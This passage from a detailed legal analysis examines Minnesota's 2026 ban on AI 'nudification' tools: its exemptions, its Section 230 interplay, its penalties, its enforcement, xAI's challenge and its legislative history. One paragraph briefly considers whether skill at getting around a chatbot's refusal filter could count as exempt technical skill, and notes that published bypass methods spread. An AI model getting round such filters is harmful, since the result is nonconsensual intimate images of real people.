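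For a company with a general-purpose product, the safest response is to switch off the capability. xAI told the court that it can deactivate Grok's image-editing feature selectively, and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the company had modified Grok's image tools for Minnesota users by the time the court considered the injunction. In August, Grok refused to nudify a test photograph submitted by FOX 9, but other sites, which the station found easily, complied. This was only one test, but it suggests that strict liability had less effect on dedicated nudification sites than on a large company with a reputation and assets to protect.

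### The technical-skill exemption

Under subdivision 3, none of the three prohibitions applies when a tool "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify an image. The act defines technical skill as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". A "human creator" must apply this skill "in directing, shaping, or controlling the output".

Most cases depend on two requirements in this wording. The skill must affect the picture, so other kinds of difficulty do not count. The tool must also *require* that skill, so the test is the least a user needs to do, not how much a particular user did. A nudification app that works at the press of a button is not exempt when a professional retoucher uses it, and software that most people would need months to learn remains exempt when a gifted beginner uses it.

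A one-click app clearly does not qualify for the exemption, because the user only chooses a photograph and presses a button. Megan Hurley, one of the Minnesota women who sought the law, told FOX 9 that "there's no special skill required besides clicking". Adding a menu of poses or body types would not help the operator, since picking from a menu is hardly a substantial use of artistic judgment.

**A chatbot that edits photographs** is not exempt if it will nudify a picture in response to a plain request. An operator could argue that users who write long, careful instructions are directing the output, but a short request in ordinary language may work just as well. xAI's complaint describes Grok Imagine as designed "so that anyone can use it", with results in seconds, and the state quotes both descriptions against the company.

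If a chatbot refuses every plain request, perhaps only someone with unusual skill can make it nudify an image. Its operator could then argue that the tool requires technical skill, which would give careful companies something close to a safe harbor, though the legislature did not write one. The argument is doubtful because skill at getting around a filter is not obviously skill at shaping a picture, and once somebody publishes a method that works, others only have to copy it.

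The exemption most clearly protects manual work in Photoshop. To make a convincing nude by hand, the user has to choose source material, blend it into the photograph and match the skin tone, light and shadow. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed satirists to manual editing for that reason. The woman in the picture may suffer the same harm as she would from a nudification tool, but she has no claim under this act against the maker of the software.

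Scale is a better reason to exempt handmade pictures than the state's point that they are easier to recognize as fake. Few people can make convincing pictures by hand, and each one takes time, whereas an app lets anyone make hundreds. The state's point does not justify the exemption because an unrealistic picture does not count as nudified anyway, so the exemption matters only when the picture is convincing.

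**Photoshop with generative fill** is a harder case. Generative fill lets a user mark part of a picture and have a generative model replace it, usually by following a short written instruction. If the feature refuses to create nudity, it raises no problem. If it doesn't, marking someone's clothes takes little more effort than using a nudification app, and the program as a whole no longer requires skill.

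The software's maker could reply that a court should judge each feature separately. The brushes and erasers would remain exempt, and only generative fill would have to block nudity. This is the more sensible reading, because the alternative would make it unlawful to offer a conventional editing program because of one new feature. The act's phrase "software, program, or other service" is loose enough to permit it. Under either reading, the maker has to stop generative fill from nudifying people. The state's brief recommends Photoshop without mentioning features like generative fill.

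A tool might produce a rough result that the user has to correct by hand to make it believable. The state describes the banned technology as so automatic that the human contribution is "irrelevant", which would not cover such a tool. The statute is stricter because it exempts a tool only if the user's contribution must be substantial, so a tool that requires a little skill is still covered. Nobody has established how much contribution counts as substantial.

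**A downloadable model that needs setup** may be too hard for most people to install. Installation can take real technological skill, which the definition includes along with artistic skill, but it does not direct, shape or control the output. If users only have to type a sentence once the model is running, the exemption probably does not apply. The developer has a stronger case if users must also adjust and correct each picture. If someone else repackages the model with a simple installer, the case for exemption fails, at least for the person who offers the new package.

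The strict liability rule is especially hard on developers who let people download their image models. A chatbot company can improve its filters after release, but these developers cannot control what people do with their copies, and the act expressly covers downloading. The developer of a general image model would have to argue that it allowed people to download a general tool, not to download one "to nudify" an image. That argument would fail for a model trained specifically to undress people.

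### App stores, hosts and search engines

The act does not mention app stores, although Hanson complained when she presented the bill to a House committee in February 2026 that nudification apps were "readily available in nearly every app store". The act's main rule also fits app stores poorly. It forbids the person who owns or controls a service to let people use that service to nudify images. An app store's owner controls the store, but customers nudify images with an app they get there.

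The state could answer that a company controls an app if it can remove the app from sale. That reading of "control" is strained, since a bookshop does not control a book just because it can take it off the shelf. The argument is more plausible if the store's owner also makes the app or runs it on its own servers.

The same reasoning applies to hosting companies. A business that only rents out server space does not ordinarily control its customer's website, but one that runs an image model for customers and returns the pictures is much closer to being an operator. Public repositories of AI models fall somewhere between the two. The Next Web cites research showing that the technology behind nudification apps often comes from these repositories. A repository lets people download the model, but the person who made and uploaded it is the more natural operator.

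A search engine neither owns nor controls the sites it lists, so only the advertising ban is likely to affect it. Including a site among ordinary search results is not promotion in the usual sense, any more than a telephone directory promotes every business in it. Selling the site a place at the top of the page looks more like advertising, as does featuring an app on an app store's front page. The operator that buys the advertisement clearly violates the ban. The act does not specify whether the company that displays it also "advertises", and federal law may decide the question for that company.

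### Section 230 and a company's own AI output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main federal protection for websites that carry other people's content. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. If a user defames a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover content that the service created or developed, even in part.

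Subdivision 7 states that the Minnesota law "does not alter or amend" the liabilities and protections in Section 230. Davis and Pampuch describe Section 230 as limiting the liability of search engines and social media platforms for what third parties post. A state cannot amend a federal statute anyway, so this clause mostly reassures companies. The rest of the subdivision is more useful to them because it directs courts to interpret the act consistently with federal law. For example, if it is unclear whether "advertise" covers a search engine that displays a customer's advertisement, and covering it would conflict with Section 230, a Minnesota court should read the word to exclude the search engine.

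Unlike Minnesota's 2023 criminal law on sexual deepfakes, the act adds no protection for internet companies beyond whatever Section 230 provides at the time. If Congress repealed Section 230, app stores and search engines could rely only on the wording of subdivision 2.

Whether Section 230 protects the operator of a nudification tool depends on who provides the resulting image. The operator can argue that the user does, because the user uploads the photograph, decides how to alter it and receives the result, while the software only carries out instructions. xAI's complaint refers to Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create".

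The opposing argument is stronger. Many courts deny protection to a company that materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a nudified image, that is the exposed body, which the operator's model generated from the user's photograph of a clothed person. A social network that displays a fake made elsewhere has not contributed in this way.

The state has made this argument harder for itself. To show that xAI has no free-speech rights at stake, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that helping users to generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does". It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), in which a federal appeals court distinguished content from tools that help people communicate. But *Dyroff* was a Section 230 case, and the website won. If users alone create Grok's pictures, xAI can say that somebody else provided them. The state could reasonably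 reply that the two laws involve different questions, and that a company can help to produce a picture without expressing anything by it. To do so, the state would have to admit that Grok contributes more than the brief suggests.

Two recent Minnesota rulings are relevant to the question but do not answer it. In March 2026, a state trial court refused to dismiss Minnesota's lawsuit over the design of TikTok. *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Judge Sullivan held that Section 230 did not bar the claims because they concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm" and not specific content. The state can describe nudification as a feature too, but liability under House File 1606 also depends on a picture's content, since the result must show a particular person's intimate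 part. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts.

The other ruling came in a challenge by X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network X, to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the claim that Section 230 overrides that law, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* explains that X had not shown the threatened harm needed for standing, the right to bring the claim. She therefore did not have to decide how far Section 230 protects a platform from a state deepfake law, which limits the ruling's value to the state as a precedent. The case also concerned people sharing deepfakes, not a company's software generating them.

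If a court ruled that Section 230 covers AI output, dedicated nudification sites could claim the same protection as chatbots, because they also work from a user's photograph and request. Minnesota could then do little to enforce its rules for operators against either.

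## Penalties, victims' lawsuits and enforcement

If an operator lets someone nudify a picture, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and the person in the picture can sue for damages. Hodsdon (2026), an assistant county attorney, notes in the guide *2026 Session Law Updates* that the act gives victims this right to sue instead of creating a crime.

### A maximum of $500,000

Subdivision 5 allows a court to order an operator to pay a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The act sets no minimum penalty.

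Some outlets misreported the penalty. FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026) described a lawsuit for "damages of at least $500,000 for each unlawful access", but $500,000 is the maximum, and it applies to the state's penalty rather than a victim's damages. An earlier version of the bill set a $500,000 minimum, which may explain the error. TechSpot (2026) wrote that companies "can be fined $500,000" for each violation, as if the amount were fixed. Attorney General Ellison (2026) correctly put the penalty at "up to $500,000 per violation" in *The Absurdity of a “Right” to Nudify Children*.

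The maximum penalty depends on the number of accesses, downloads and uses, not the number of victims. If a student downloads an app and nudifies three photographs of the same classmate, that is one download and three uses, so the operator's maximum could be $2 million, or more if each opening of the app is a separate access. The act does not specify whether a court should count these acts separately or treat the whole episode as one violation.

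The penalty's wording fits the advertising ban poorly. A marketing agency that promotes a nudification site breaks the law, but promoting a site is not accessing, downloading or using it. The attorney general could argue that every visit the advertisement produced counts against the agency. If that argument failed, the agency might face only the smaller penalty in section 8.31, the general statute that the attorney general uses to enforce House File 1606.

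### The attorney general's powers under section 8.31

Section 8.31 covers unlawful practices in business, commerce and trade. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Additional Duties of Attorney General* (2025), the attorney general can begin an investigation on "reasonable ground to believe" that someone has broken such a law or is about to. The office can then:

- send written questions, which the recipient has 20 days to answer;
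- demand documents and other records on at least 15 days' notice;
- take sworn testimony, also on at least 15 days' notice.

The attorney general can do all of this without a lawsuit or a judge's permission, but needs a court order to compel someone who refuses. An operator's records could show how many pictures its tool nudified, how many of its users were in Minnesota, and whether it knew that its filters were failing. The office can also question people who are not suspects. For example, a payment company may know who runs an otherwise anonymous nudification site.

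The attorney general can settle a case by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop, which may include a payment. A court must approve it. The promise is not an admission of wrongdoing, but breaking it is contempt of court. A company whose image editor briefly produced nudified pictures, but has since fixed the fault, would have good reason to prefer this to a trial.

If there is no settlement, the attorney general can sue for a penalty and an injunction, which is a court order to stop. The court can issue an injunction even before the first violation if one is about to happen. It can also appoint an administrator to monitor a business or wind it up. That would be extreme for a company with a general-purpose chatbot, but reasonable for a company whose only product is nudification.

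Section 8.31 allows the court to award the same remedies in the attorney general's lawsuit that injured people could obtain in their own, including damages. The state could therefore seek compensation for the people depicted as well as a penalty, which would help those who cannot afford to sue.

Section 8.31 ordinarily limits a civil penalty to $25,000. The limit in House File 1606 is 20 times as high.

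### What may guide the court

Neither statute lists factors for setting the penalty amount. Section 8.31 leaves it "to be determined by the court", and House File 1606 adds only the higher ceiling. A judge would probably consider how many people the operator harmed, whether any were children, how much money it made and how much it can pay. Whether the operator built the tool for nudification or tried to prevent that use would probably matter too.

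That last consideration partly makes up for the lack of a safe harbor, because a company that took precautions has a good argument for a small penalty. A company that tested its filters and closed a gap within hours should pay far less than one that advertised the ability to undress strangers. The act does not guarantee this, however, so a careful company has to rely on the judge's discretion or on the attorney general's decision not to sue.

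The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines, and in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) the US Supreme Court held that this rule binds the states. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the court struck down a forfeiture of about $357,000 as "grossly disproportional" to the offense of failing to report cash that the owner was taking out of the country. Both cases concerned the seizure of property, but an operator could use the same principle to challenge a very large civil penalty.

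### The $50 billion calculation

xAI's most striking figure is $50 billion. As TechSpot reports, the company argued that a business whose users generated 100,000 nudified images would face a penalty of that size. The multiplication is correct: 100,000 violations at $500,000 each come to $50 billion. But this is the most that a court could order under the act, and there are several reasons why it does not predict an award.

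The court chooses the penalty for each violation. At $1,000 per violation, 100,000 violations would cost $100 million, and at $50 they would cost $5 million. The act allows both totals.

The state would also have to prove the number of violations. xAI made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, but a report does not establish that an image showed an identifiable person, that the original picture left out the intimate part, or that the case had any connection with Minnesota. If every report did count as a violation, penalties of $500,000 each would total almost $37 billion. The act does not expressly limit the count to events in Minnesota, but a court would probably hesitate to let one state collect penalties for uses worldwide.

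Laws that set a penalty for each violation often produce large theoretical totals. Under the federal removal duty, the maximum penalty for 100,000 violations would be about $5.3 billion, far more than most companies could pay.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the court that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other matters. That is about one percent of $50 billion. It gives some idea of the losses the company was preparing for, though it is not an estimate of liability under Minnesota's law.

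Still, xAI's calculation supports a narrower complaint. The act does not cap total penalties or specify what a company would pay for a typical violation. The attorney general could use the theoretical maximum as leverage in settlement talks, even if no judge would impose it. A company unsure whether it would win in court might remove a lawful feature to avoid the risk.

### What the person depicted can recover

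Subdivision 4 gives the right to sue to an "individual depicted" in an image that someone nudified in violation of the act. That person's spouse or employer has no claim under this subdivision, even if the image harmed them too. A parent or guardian would ordinarily sue on behalf of a child. The defendant is usually the tool's operator.

The plaintiff has to prove that the picture meets the definition of a nudified image and that the defendant's tool produced it. The second part may be difficult because a finished picture may not show which tool made it, and the best evidence is likely to be on the user's phone or in his payment records. In testimony quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, RAINN reported that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. Those victims will often not know which tool he used either.

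A plaintiff who wins can receive compensatory damages of up to three times her actual damages, including damages for mental anguish or suffering. Megan Hurley told legislators that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt after learning about the pictures of her. Lost pay is fairly easy to prove with records, but mental anguish, which will be the greater part of the harm for many victims, is harder to measure.

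Suppose a woman loses $10,000 in pay, spends $6,000 on therapy and persuades the court that her mental anguish is worth $24,000. Her actual damages are $40,000. She can receive at most three times that amount in compensatory damages, or $120,000, which includes the original $40,000. The court may award less, because the act allows damages "up to" the tripled figure and does not specify when a plaintiff should receive the full amount.

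An operator might argue that "actual damages" means only financial losses. The base would then be $16,000, and the limit on all compensatory damages, including those for anguish, would be $48,000. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but the broader reading is better. Anguish is a loss the woman actually suffered, and the narrower reading would give the least to victims whose injuries are mainly psychological.

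Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, come on top of the $120,000, and the act does not cap them. Minnesota's general statute on punitive damages requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant deliberately disregarded the rights or safety of others. If courts apply that standard here, as seems likely, the operator's state of mind will affect whether it owes punitive damages. A company whose filter failed once would owe compensation but probably no punitive damages, while the owner of a site that advertises undressing would be much more likely to owe both.

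The plaintiff can also recover reasonable attorney fees and costs. These could easily exceed $120,000 in a case against a large company, so few people could afford to sue without this provision. Finally, she can ask for an injunction, such as an order that the operator stop nudifying pictures of her. Such an injunction would not remove copies that a user has already saved or posted.

The 2023 civil claim for sharing sexual deepfakes is more generous in one respect, because a plaintiff can receive up to $100,000 beyond her damages. Under House File 1606, a woman who can prove only a small loss may receive only a small award. If someone nudified her photograph and then shared the result, she could bring both claims, but against different defendants.

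A victory by the state might make a later private lawsuit easier. When an injured person sues a business under section 8.31, an earlier court finding against the business counts as initial evidence of the violation, but a settlement without such a finding does not. The rule does not mention claims under House File 1606, so a plaintiff who wanted to use it would have to sue under both statutes and persuade the court that section 8.31 gives her a separate claim.

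The law does not help the women who asked for it with the pictures that led them to the Capitol, because it applies only to claims that arise on or after August 1, 2026. Jessica Guistolise, one of the women who testified, learned about the pictures of her in June 2024. A person who now discovers a picture made before the cutoff may have the same problem. If the injury occurs at the moment of nudification, as the state argues, her claim arose when the software made the picture rather than when she found it.

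### Where the penalty money goes

The Minnesota Legislature originally directed civil penalties into the general fund, the state's main account. On July 1 each year, the amount collected in the previous year would go to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the state's public safety department, for grants to organizations that help victims of sexual assault, domestic violence, child abuse and other crimes. Permitted uses included hotel stays, direct assistance to victims and competitive wages for staff, and the act allowed up to five percent for administering the grants.

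The Minnesota Legislature (2026) revised these arrangements by amending subdivision 5 in House File 4188, a long commerce bill mostly about banking, insurance and securities. The governor approved it on May 27, 20 days after signing the nudification law, and it became chapter 124 of the year's laws. According to Davis and Pampuch, civil penalties now go into the state's victims of crime account, which the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 35--H.F.No. 2432* had created a year earlier.

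The change left the maximum penalty at $500,000. A proposed Minnesota Senate amendment to House File 4188 repeated that figure, and in July Minnesota House Public Information Services' *New Laws Effective Aug. 1, 2026* (2026) still listed it, with the money going to grants for victim services as before.

Chapter 124 also raised the yearly limit on how much money from the attorney general's other consumer cases can go into a fund for cheated consumers. The fund receives half of certain recoveries, up to $10 million a year, but only if the law has not set that money aside for another purpose. Nudification penalties are already set aside for crime victims, so they should go to them in full.

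The person in a nudified picture has no special right to this money. She might benefit indirectly if a local organization used a grant to give her counseling or an advocate. For her to receive money from the operator, a court must award her damages in her own lawsuit or in the attorney general's.

### Operators outside Minnesota

Under subdivision 6, a court has jurisdiction over a lawsuit if either the plaintiff or the defendant lives in Minnesota. The plaintiff may file in her home county. But the US Constitution also requires a connection between the defendant and the state, and a state statute cannot override that requirement.

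A state's courts do not have jurisdiction over an out-of-state defendant merely because the plaintiff lives there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a Georgia police officer seized two travelers' money at an airport in Atlanta, and they sued him in Nevada, where they lived. The US Supreme Court held that the Nevada court had no jurisdiction over the officer, because he had done nothing in Nevada and the plaintiffs were his only link to it.

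The same difficulty could arise under House File 1606. If a man in Minneapolis pays a California company to nudify a photograph of his neighbor, the company has sold its service to someone in Minnesota, and the neighbor has a good argument for suing there. If a man in Texas uses the same site on a photograph of a Minnesota woman, the company may not know that Minnesota is involved. Subdivision 6 covers both lawsuits, but the second might fail on constitutional grounds unless the company has other relevant business in the state.

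The law is harder to enforce against foreign and anonymous operators, even when a court has jurisdiction over them. Whoever sues must first identify the owner and deliver the court papers. If the owner ignores them, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but the plaintiff must then find money or property that a court can seize. Courts in other countries may refuse to enforce an American judgment, particularly one for a penalty owed to a government.

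Operators can be out of a court's reach, just as the state says users often are. In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, in which the US Supreme Court observed that suing the distributor may be the only practical option when a great many users break the law. An operator is a more efficient target than its users, because stopping one operator can prevent thousands of pictures. But the distributors in *Grokster* were known companies that defended themselves in court, while the owner of an anonymous website may be unknown and may not appear in court.

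When a site is based abroad, the attorney general can still use section 8.31 to seek records from payment companies and web hosts that do business in Minnesota, and can use the advertising ban against a local marketer who promotes the site. These steps could reduce the site's customers or reveal who owns it, but they would not necessarily shut it down. The act does not require payment companies or internet providers to cut it off.

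### Enforcement since August 1

No enforcement action by the attorney general and no private lawsuit under House File 1606 was publicly known as of early December 2026. The attorney general had about two months to act before the appeals court halted enforcement.

The lack of public cases does not prove that nobody used the law. The attorney general can send questions and demand documents under section 8.31 without filing anything in court, and a private lawsuit in a county court might go unnoticed. Two months is also a short time to discover a picture, trace it to a tool and prepare a case.

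Minnesota had not used the law against xAI by August 14, when the state filed its brief in the company's lawsuit. The state called the suit a "pre-enforcement" challenge and argued that xAI had not alleged that the law was unconstitutional as applied to the company. xAI's changes to Grok for Minnesota users may have reduced the number of violations there.

People elsewhere have sued xAI over similar pictures, but not under Minnesota's law. The August brief lists a proposed class action by five children in California, two cases that families filed in Arkansas and a claim by a British member of Parliament. All began before August 1. These cases show that some victims can identify the tool and find lawyers willing to sue a large company, two things a Minnesota plaintiff would also need to do.

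It is unclear whether the October halt also stops private lawsuits. MPR News reported that the court had blocked the law, and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* described the whole ban as on hold. But xAI sued only the attorney general, and a federal court's order normally binds only the parties to the case and those acting with them. If an operator nudified a woman's picture after August 1, she could argue that the order does not bind her and that she can still sue in state court. The operator would probably respond that the law is unconstitutional, and the state judge might wait for the outcome of the federal appeal before deciding.

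## How the bill became law

Molly Kelley, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley campaigned for House File 1606 after a man they had all known for years used nudification technology to turn ordinary photographs from their private Facebook pages into pornographic pictures and videos. Kelley and Guistolise found out in June 2024. Legislators first considered a ban in February 2025, failed to pass it that year, and approved it in April 2026 with one dissenting vote.

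### The pictures of more than 80 women

The man had been the best friend of Kelley's husband for 20 years. He had also been a roommate of Guistolise and her future husband. He made the pictures of Guistolise from a family photo, and she told legislators that he had done the same to more than 80 other women. *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, the Minnesota House's news report on the hearing, gives the total as 80. MPR News reported that many of the women were acquaintances of Kelley.

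Kelley was six months pregnant when she learned about the pictures. She told legislators her doctors worried about her health and that she stopped going in to work because she kept wondering where the pictures were. She has since removed all photos of her children from the internet, but she doubts this protects them. In her testimony, quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, she said "any child on any playground can be turned into a target in seconds".

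Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She said that when she goes out to dinner with her husband, she looks around and wonders who knows. She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the pictures. Because she cannot find out where they have gone, she expects to tell every future employer too.

Hurley missed two months of work and spent part of that time, and part of her savings, helping to identify and notify the other women. She had never taken or sent a nude photograph. She fears a stranger will run one of the fakes through a reverse image search, find out where she works and turn up there. She said in CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law* that she had changed her working hours to avoid being alone.

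Hurley took the pictures to local police and the FBI. According to the Minnesota House, she told the committee in February 2026 that existing law offered "no path to justice for us". Minnesota's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes required proof that someone had intentionally shared the pictures. The women believed the pictures had spread, but they had no proof of who had shared them. RAINN reported in a 2026 press release, *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps*, that pictures of Kelley had gone across the internet.

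The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act did not cover anything the man had published before May 2025, because a criminal law cannot punish earlier conduct. Kelley had testified for the act in 2024. Hurley told the committee that the act did not go far enough because it still allowed people to create the pictures.

The women supported a bill that put the duty on companies rather than making it a crime to create nudified images. Kelley was studying law at the time, and RAINN credits her with helping to create the bill and campaigning for it.

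### The 2025 bill

Sen. Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat from Apple Valley, introduced Senate File 1119 on February 6, 2025. Two Republicans, Eric Lucero and Zach Duckworth, and two other Democrats joined her as authors. The House version, House File 1606, followed on February 26. The bill's official history, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606*, lists the same drafting number as the Senate bill, because Minnesota legislators often introduce one draft in both chambers and settle on a single text later.

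The Senate's judiciary committee held the first hearing on February 19, 2025. Maye Quade told members that anyone could turn a photograph of their children or grandchildren into a realistic pornographic video, and that children could do the same to classmates and teachers. She described the bill as narrow, requiring companies only to turn off one function. "You can still make pictures of people with purple hair," she said in FOX 9's *‘Nudification’ fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion*.

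Sandi Johnson of RAINN compared the bill to the state's response to methamphetamine, when legislators targeted the chemicals that people used to make the drug. The strategy is to control the supply, which is easier than catching everyone who misuses it. One of those chemicals, pseudoephedrine, is a common cold remedy, and the law restricts how people buy it without banning it. A general image editor also has lawful uses, and its maker would have to separate them from nudification, a difficulty that Johnson did not raise.

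The committee set the bill aside so that members could amend it, and returned to it on March 28, when several dozen bills were on the agenda. Shannon Shevlin was the only person to testify, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2025). Members adopted a rewritten text by voice vote and sent the bill to the commerce committee.

That committee met on April 3 to consider only this bill. The Minnesota Senate's *Agenda* (2025) listed Hurley and Guistolise as witnesses. The meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to the Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2025), the committee "laid over" the bill, meaning that it postponed a decision. It did not take the bill up again for more than a year.

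The proposal got another chance that spring when legislators folded it into an omnibus bill, a large package of measures on public safety and the courts, according to FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*. The House and Senate had passed different packages, so a conference committee of members from both chambers had to agree on one, and the nudification ban was dropped during the negotiations.

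FOX 9 does not explain why the negotiators left the ban out. They may have objected to the ban itself, run out of time, or traded it for something else. Strong opposition to the idea is unlikely given the nearly unanimous votes a year later, though by then the text had changed and the public knew much more about nudification.

A Minnesota legislature sits for two years, and a bill that does not pass in the first year can continue in the second, so Maye Quade did not have to start again.

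### The House hearings of 2026

The House took the lead on the bill in 2026, after the Senate had done most of the work in 2025. Rep. Jessica Hanson, a Democrat from Burnsville, became chief author of House File 1606 on February 17, two days before its hearing in the commerce committee. The change came so late that the agenda still listed the previous author, Rep. Zack Stephenson (Minnesota House, 2026).

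The committee took up the bill last on the morning of February 19, after four others. Hanson told members that the technology had helped predators to profit and that the legislature was "already arriving too late to this work". Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley were the only witnesses, and the committee heard them but had no time left for its members to discuss the bill.

RAINN supplied written material for the hearing, including figures on the use of nudification apps, and passed on a statement from another woman, Mallory Jones. A man had used her Instagram photographs to make fake nudes, then posted them on several pornography sites with her name. She found out more than seven months later, after people had viewed them hundreds of thousands of times. Her case differed from that of the three witnesses because the man had plainly published the pictures, and existing law covered publication.

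The Minnesota House's *Commerce Finance and Policy Committee Minutes* (2026) show that the committee laid the bill over for possible inclusion in an omnibus bill. The proposal had failed by that route in 2025. On March 10, however, the committee brought the bill back, adopted another amendment and sent it to the judiciary committee as a separate bill. Hanson and Rep. Kristin Bahner presented it, and nobody else testified. The whole item took four minutes, according to the video index in the same document.

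The judiciary committee considered the bill on March 26. RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel submitted written testimony describing the helplessness, anxiety and depression that victims report, and estimating how many sexualized images people had made with Grok, an AI tool on a large social network. Misuse of Grok that winter had made the subject national news. The committee added one definition and approved the bill, and on April 7 the House placed it on the list of bills awaiting a floor vote.

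RAINN was involved throughout. Its staff testified in 2025, and it gave both House committees written evidence. In April 2026 it publicized the bill and urged Walz to sign it. RAINN could show that the Minnesota case the women brought to the committees was one of many.

### How the text changed

The law Walz signed differs in several ways from Maye Quade's first draft. Most of the changes favor companies, but some extend the ban.

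| Version | Civil penalty for each access, download or use | Who can sue | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, February 2025 | At least $500,000 | Any individual injured by a violation | None |
| Senate judiciary committee, March 28, 2025 | At most $500,000 | An individual depicted in a nudified image | Ban on nudifying for a user; grants for victim services |
| House commerce committee, March 10, 2026 | At most $500,000 | An individual depicted in a nudified image | Advertising ban; technical-skill exemption; Section 230 clause |
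| House judiciary committee, after March 26, 2026 | At most $500,000 | An individual depicted in a nudified image | Definition of "identifiable individual" |

The penalty first changed in the Minnesota Senate, where the judiciary committee replaced the $500,000 minimum with a $500,000 maximum on March 28, 2025. The minutes record the vote but not the reason for it. The committee probably made the change because the original wording gave judges no discretion to impose less, so a small firm whose filter failed once would have owed at least $500,000. xAI's figure of $50 billion for 100,000 images, a maximum under the final law, would have been the minimum under the first draft.

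The House was slower to make the change. Pampuch, the House analyst, still described a penalty of "not less than $500,000" in the summary dated March 10, 2026, but the text that came out of the commerce committee's meeting that day, the Minnesota House's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026), sets a maximum instead. The analyst probably worked from an earlier draft. The summary was labeled as the new version, so a reporter who relied on it would have got the penalty wrong.

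Lawmakers also narrowed **the right to sue**. The first draft allowed a lawsuit by any "individual injured by a violation". That might have included a husband who lost clients because of fake pictures of his wife, or a child whose classmates had passed around fake pictures of a parent. In March 2025, the Senate committee limited the right to people depicted in the images, and the House bill matched it by March 10, 2026. The minutes again record no reason, but the change makes it easier for an operator to predict who might sue.

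The technical-skill exemption first appeared in the House and was in the bill by the time the House commerce committee approved it on March 10. The Senate's 2025 text, which applied to any service that "creates, generates, or edits images or videos", did not include the exemption. Under that text, the owner of a conventional photo editor would have broken the law whenever a skilled retoucher used the program to make a convincing nude by hand. The exemption brought the text closer to what Maye Quade had told the Senate she wanted, which was for companies to switch off an automatic function.

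The House also dropped the Senate's phrase about services that create, generate or edit images. The phrase would have helped app stores and search engines, which do none of these, argue that the main prohibition did not apply to them. The House may have cut it only because it seemed redundant, since nearly every service used to nudify a picture edits or generates images.

The advertising ban was in the House bill by the hearing on February 19, 2026. RAINN's testimony about slogans on social media reached the legislature five weeks later, so it cannot have prompted the ban, although RAINN may have raised the issue privately earlier. The clause preserving Section 230 had been added by March 10.

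After the March 26 hearing, the judiciary committee made the last change to the bill, adding a definition of an identifiable individual. Both chambers passed the resulting text, the second amended version of the Minnesota House's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026). None of the versions mentioned consent or satire, two of the main issues in xAI's later lawsuit.

### Little public opposition

No technology company or civil-liberties group testified against House File 1606 at either of the commerce committee's 2026 hearings. The exemption and the Section 230 clause look like responses to objections, but the minutes do not record anyone asking for them.

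The ACLU of Minnesota, the state's best-known civil-liberties organization, supported the bill, although the ACLU often opposes restrictions on speech. Its page *HF 1606* (2026) endorses civil penalties for the owners of websites and software. However, the page dates from February 16, before the 2026 amendments, and describes nudification tools as producing "non-consensual explicit deepfake content". The bill also applied to pictures that the subject had agreed to. The group's support is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge the law's harder cases.

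The industry was watching the legislature. On April 24, the day after the House passed the nudification ban (House File 1606), the trade association NetChoice (2026) wrote to a Senate committee opposing a separate bill on liability for chatbots. NetChoice objected to vague standards, strict liability and a threat to lawful AI-generated content. Three months later, xAI made much the same complaints about the nudification ban.

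The commerce committee did not hear the case against the bill from anyone affected by it, and nobody at its hearings had to explain how the bill should treat an image of a shirtless politician or a virtual fitting room. Companies may have seen little to gain by opposing a bill against fake nudes while three of the women depicted in them sat in the room.

### The House vote

The House took up the bill on April 23. Republicans and Democrats held 67 seats each, so any amendment needed at least one vote from the other party.

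Rep. Ben Bakeberg, a Republican, proposed an amendment requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if at least a third of the pages viewed in a month contained material harmful to minors. The commerce committee had heard his separate age verification bill on the same morning that the three women testified, and had laid it over too. The amendment failed on a 67–67 tie, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against, according to the Minnesota House's *Journal of the House* (2026).

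The defeat of the age-verification proposal kept the bill to one subject. Age verification raises free-speech questions because adults must identify themselves to see lawful material. Combining the two proposals would have given opponents another reason to vote no or to sue.

The bill then passed 132 to 1, with one member not voting. Rep. Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, cast the only vote against it. MPR News reports that he argued the bill did not address the root cause or prevent nudification in the future.

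Supporters Hurley and Hanson made the opposite claim, telling CBS News that the law's chief merit was that it addressed what they saw as the source of the problem, the technology. Roach may have been thinking of the people who make the pictures, whom the bill does not punish. He may also have doubted that a state could stop tools run from outside its borders. Either would be a serious objection, but neither explains why having no law would be better.

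### The Senate vote
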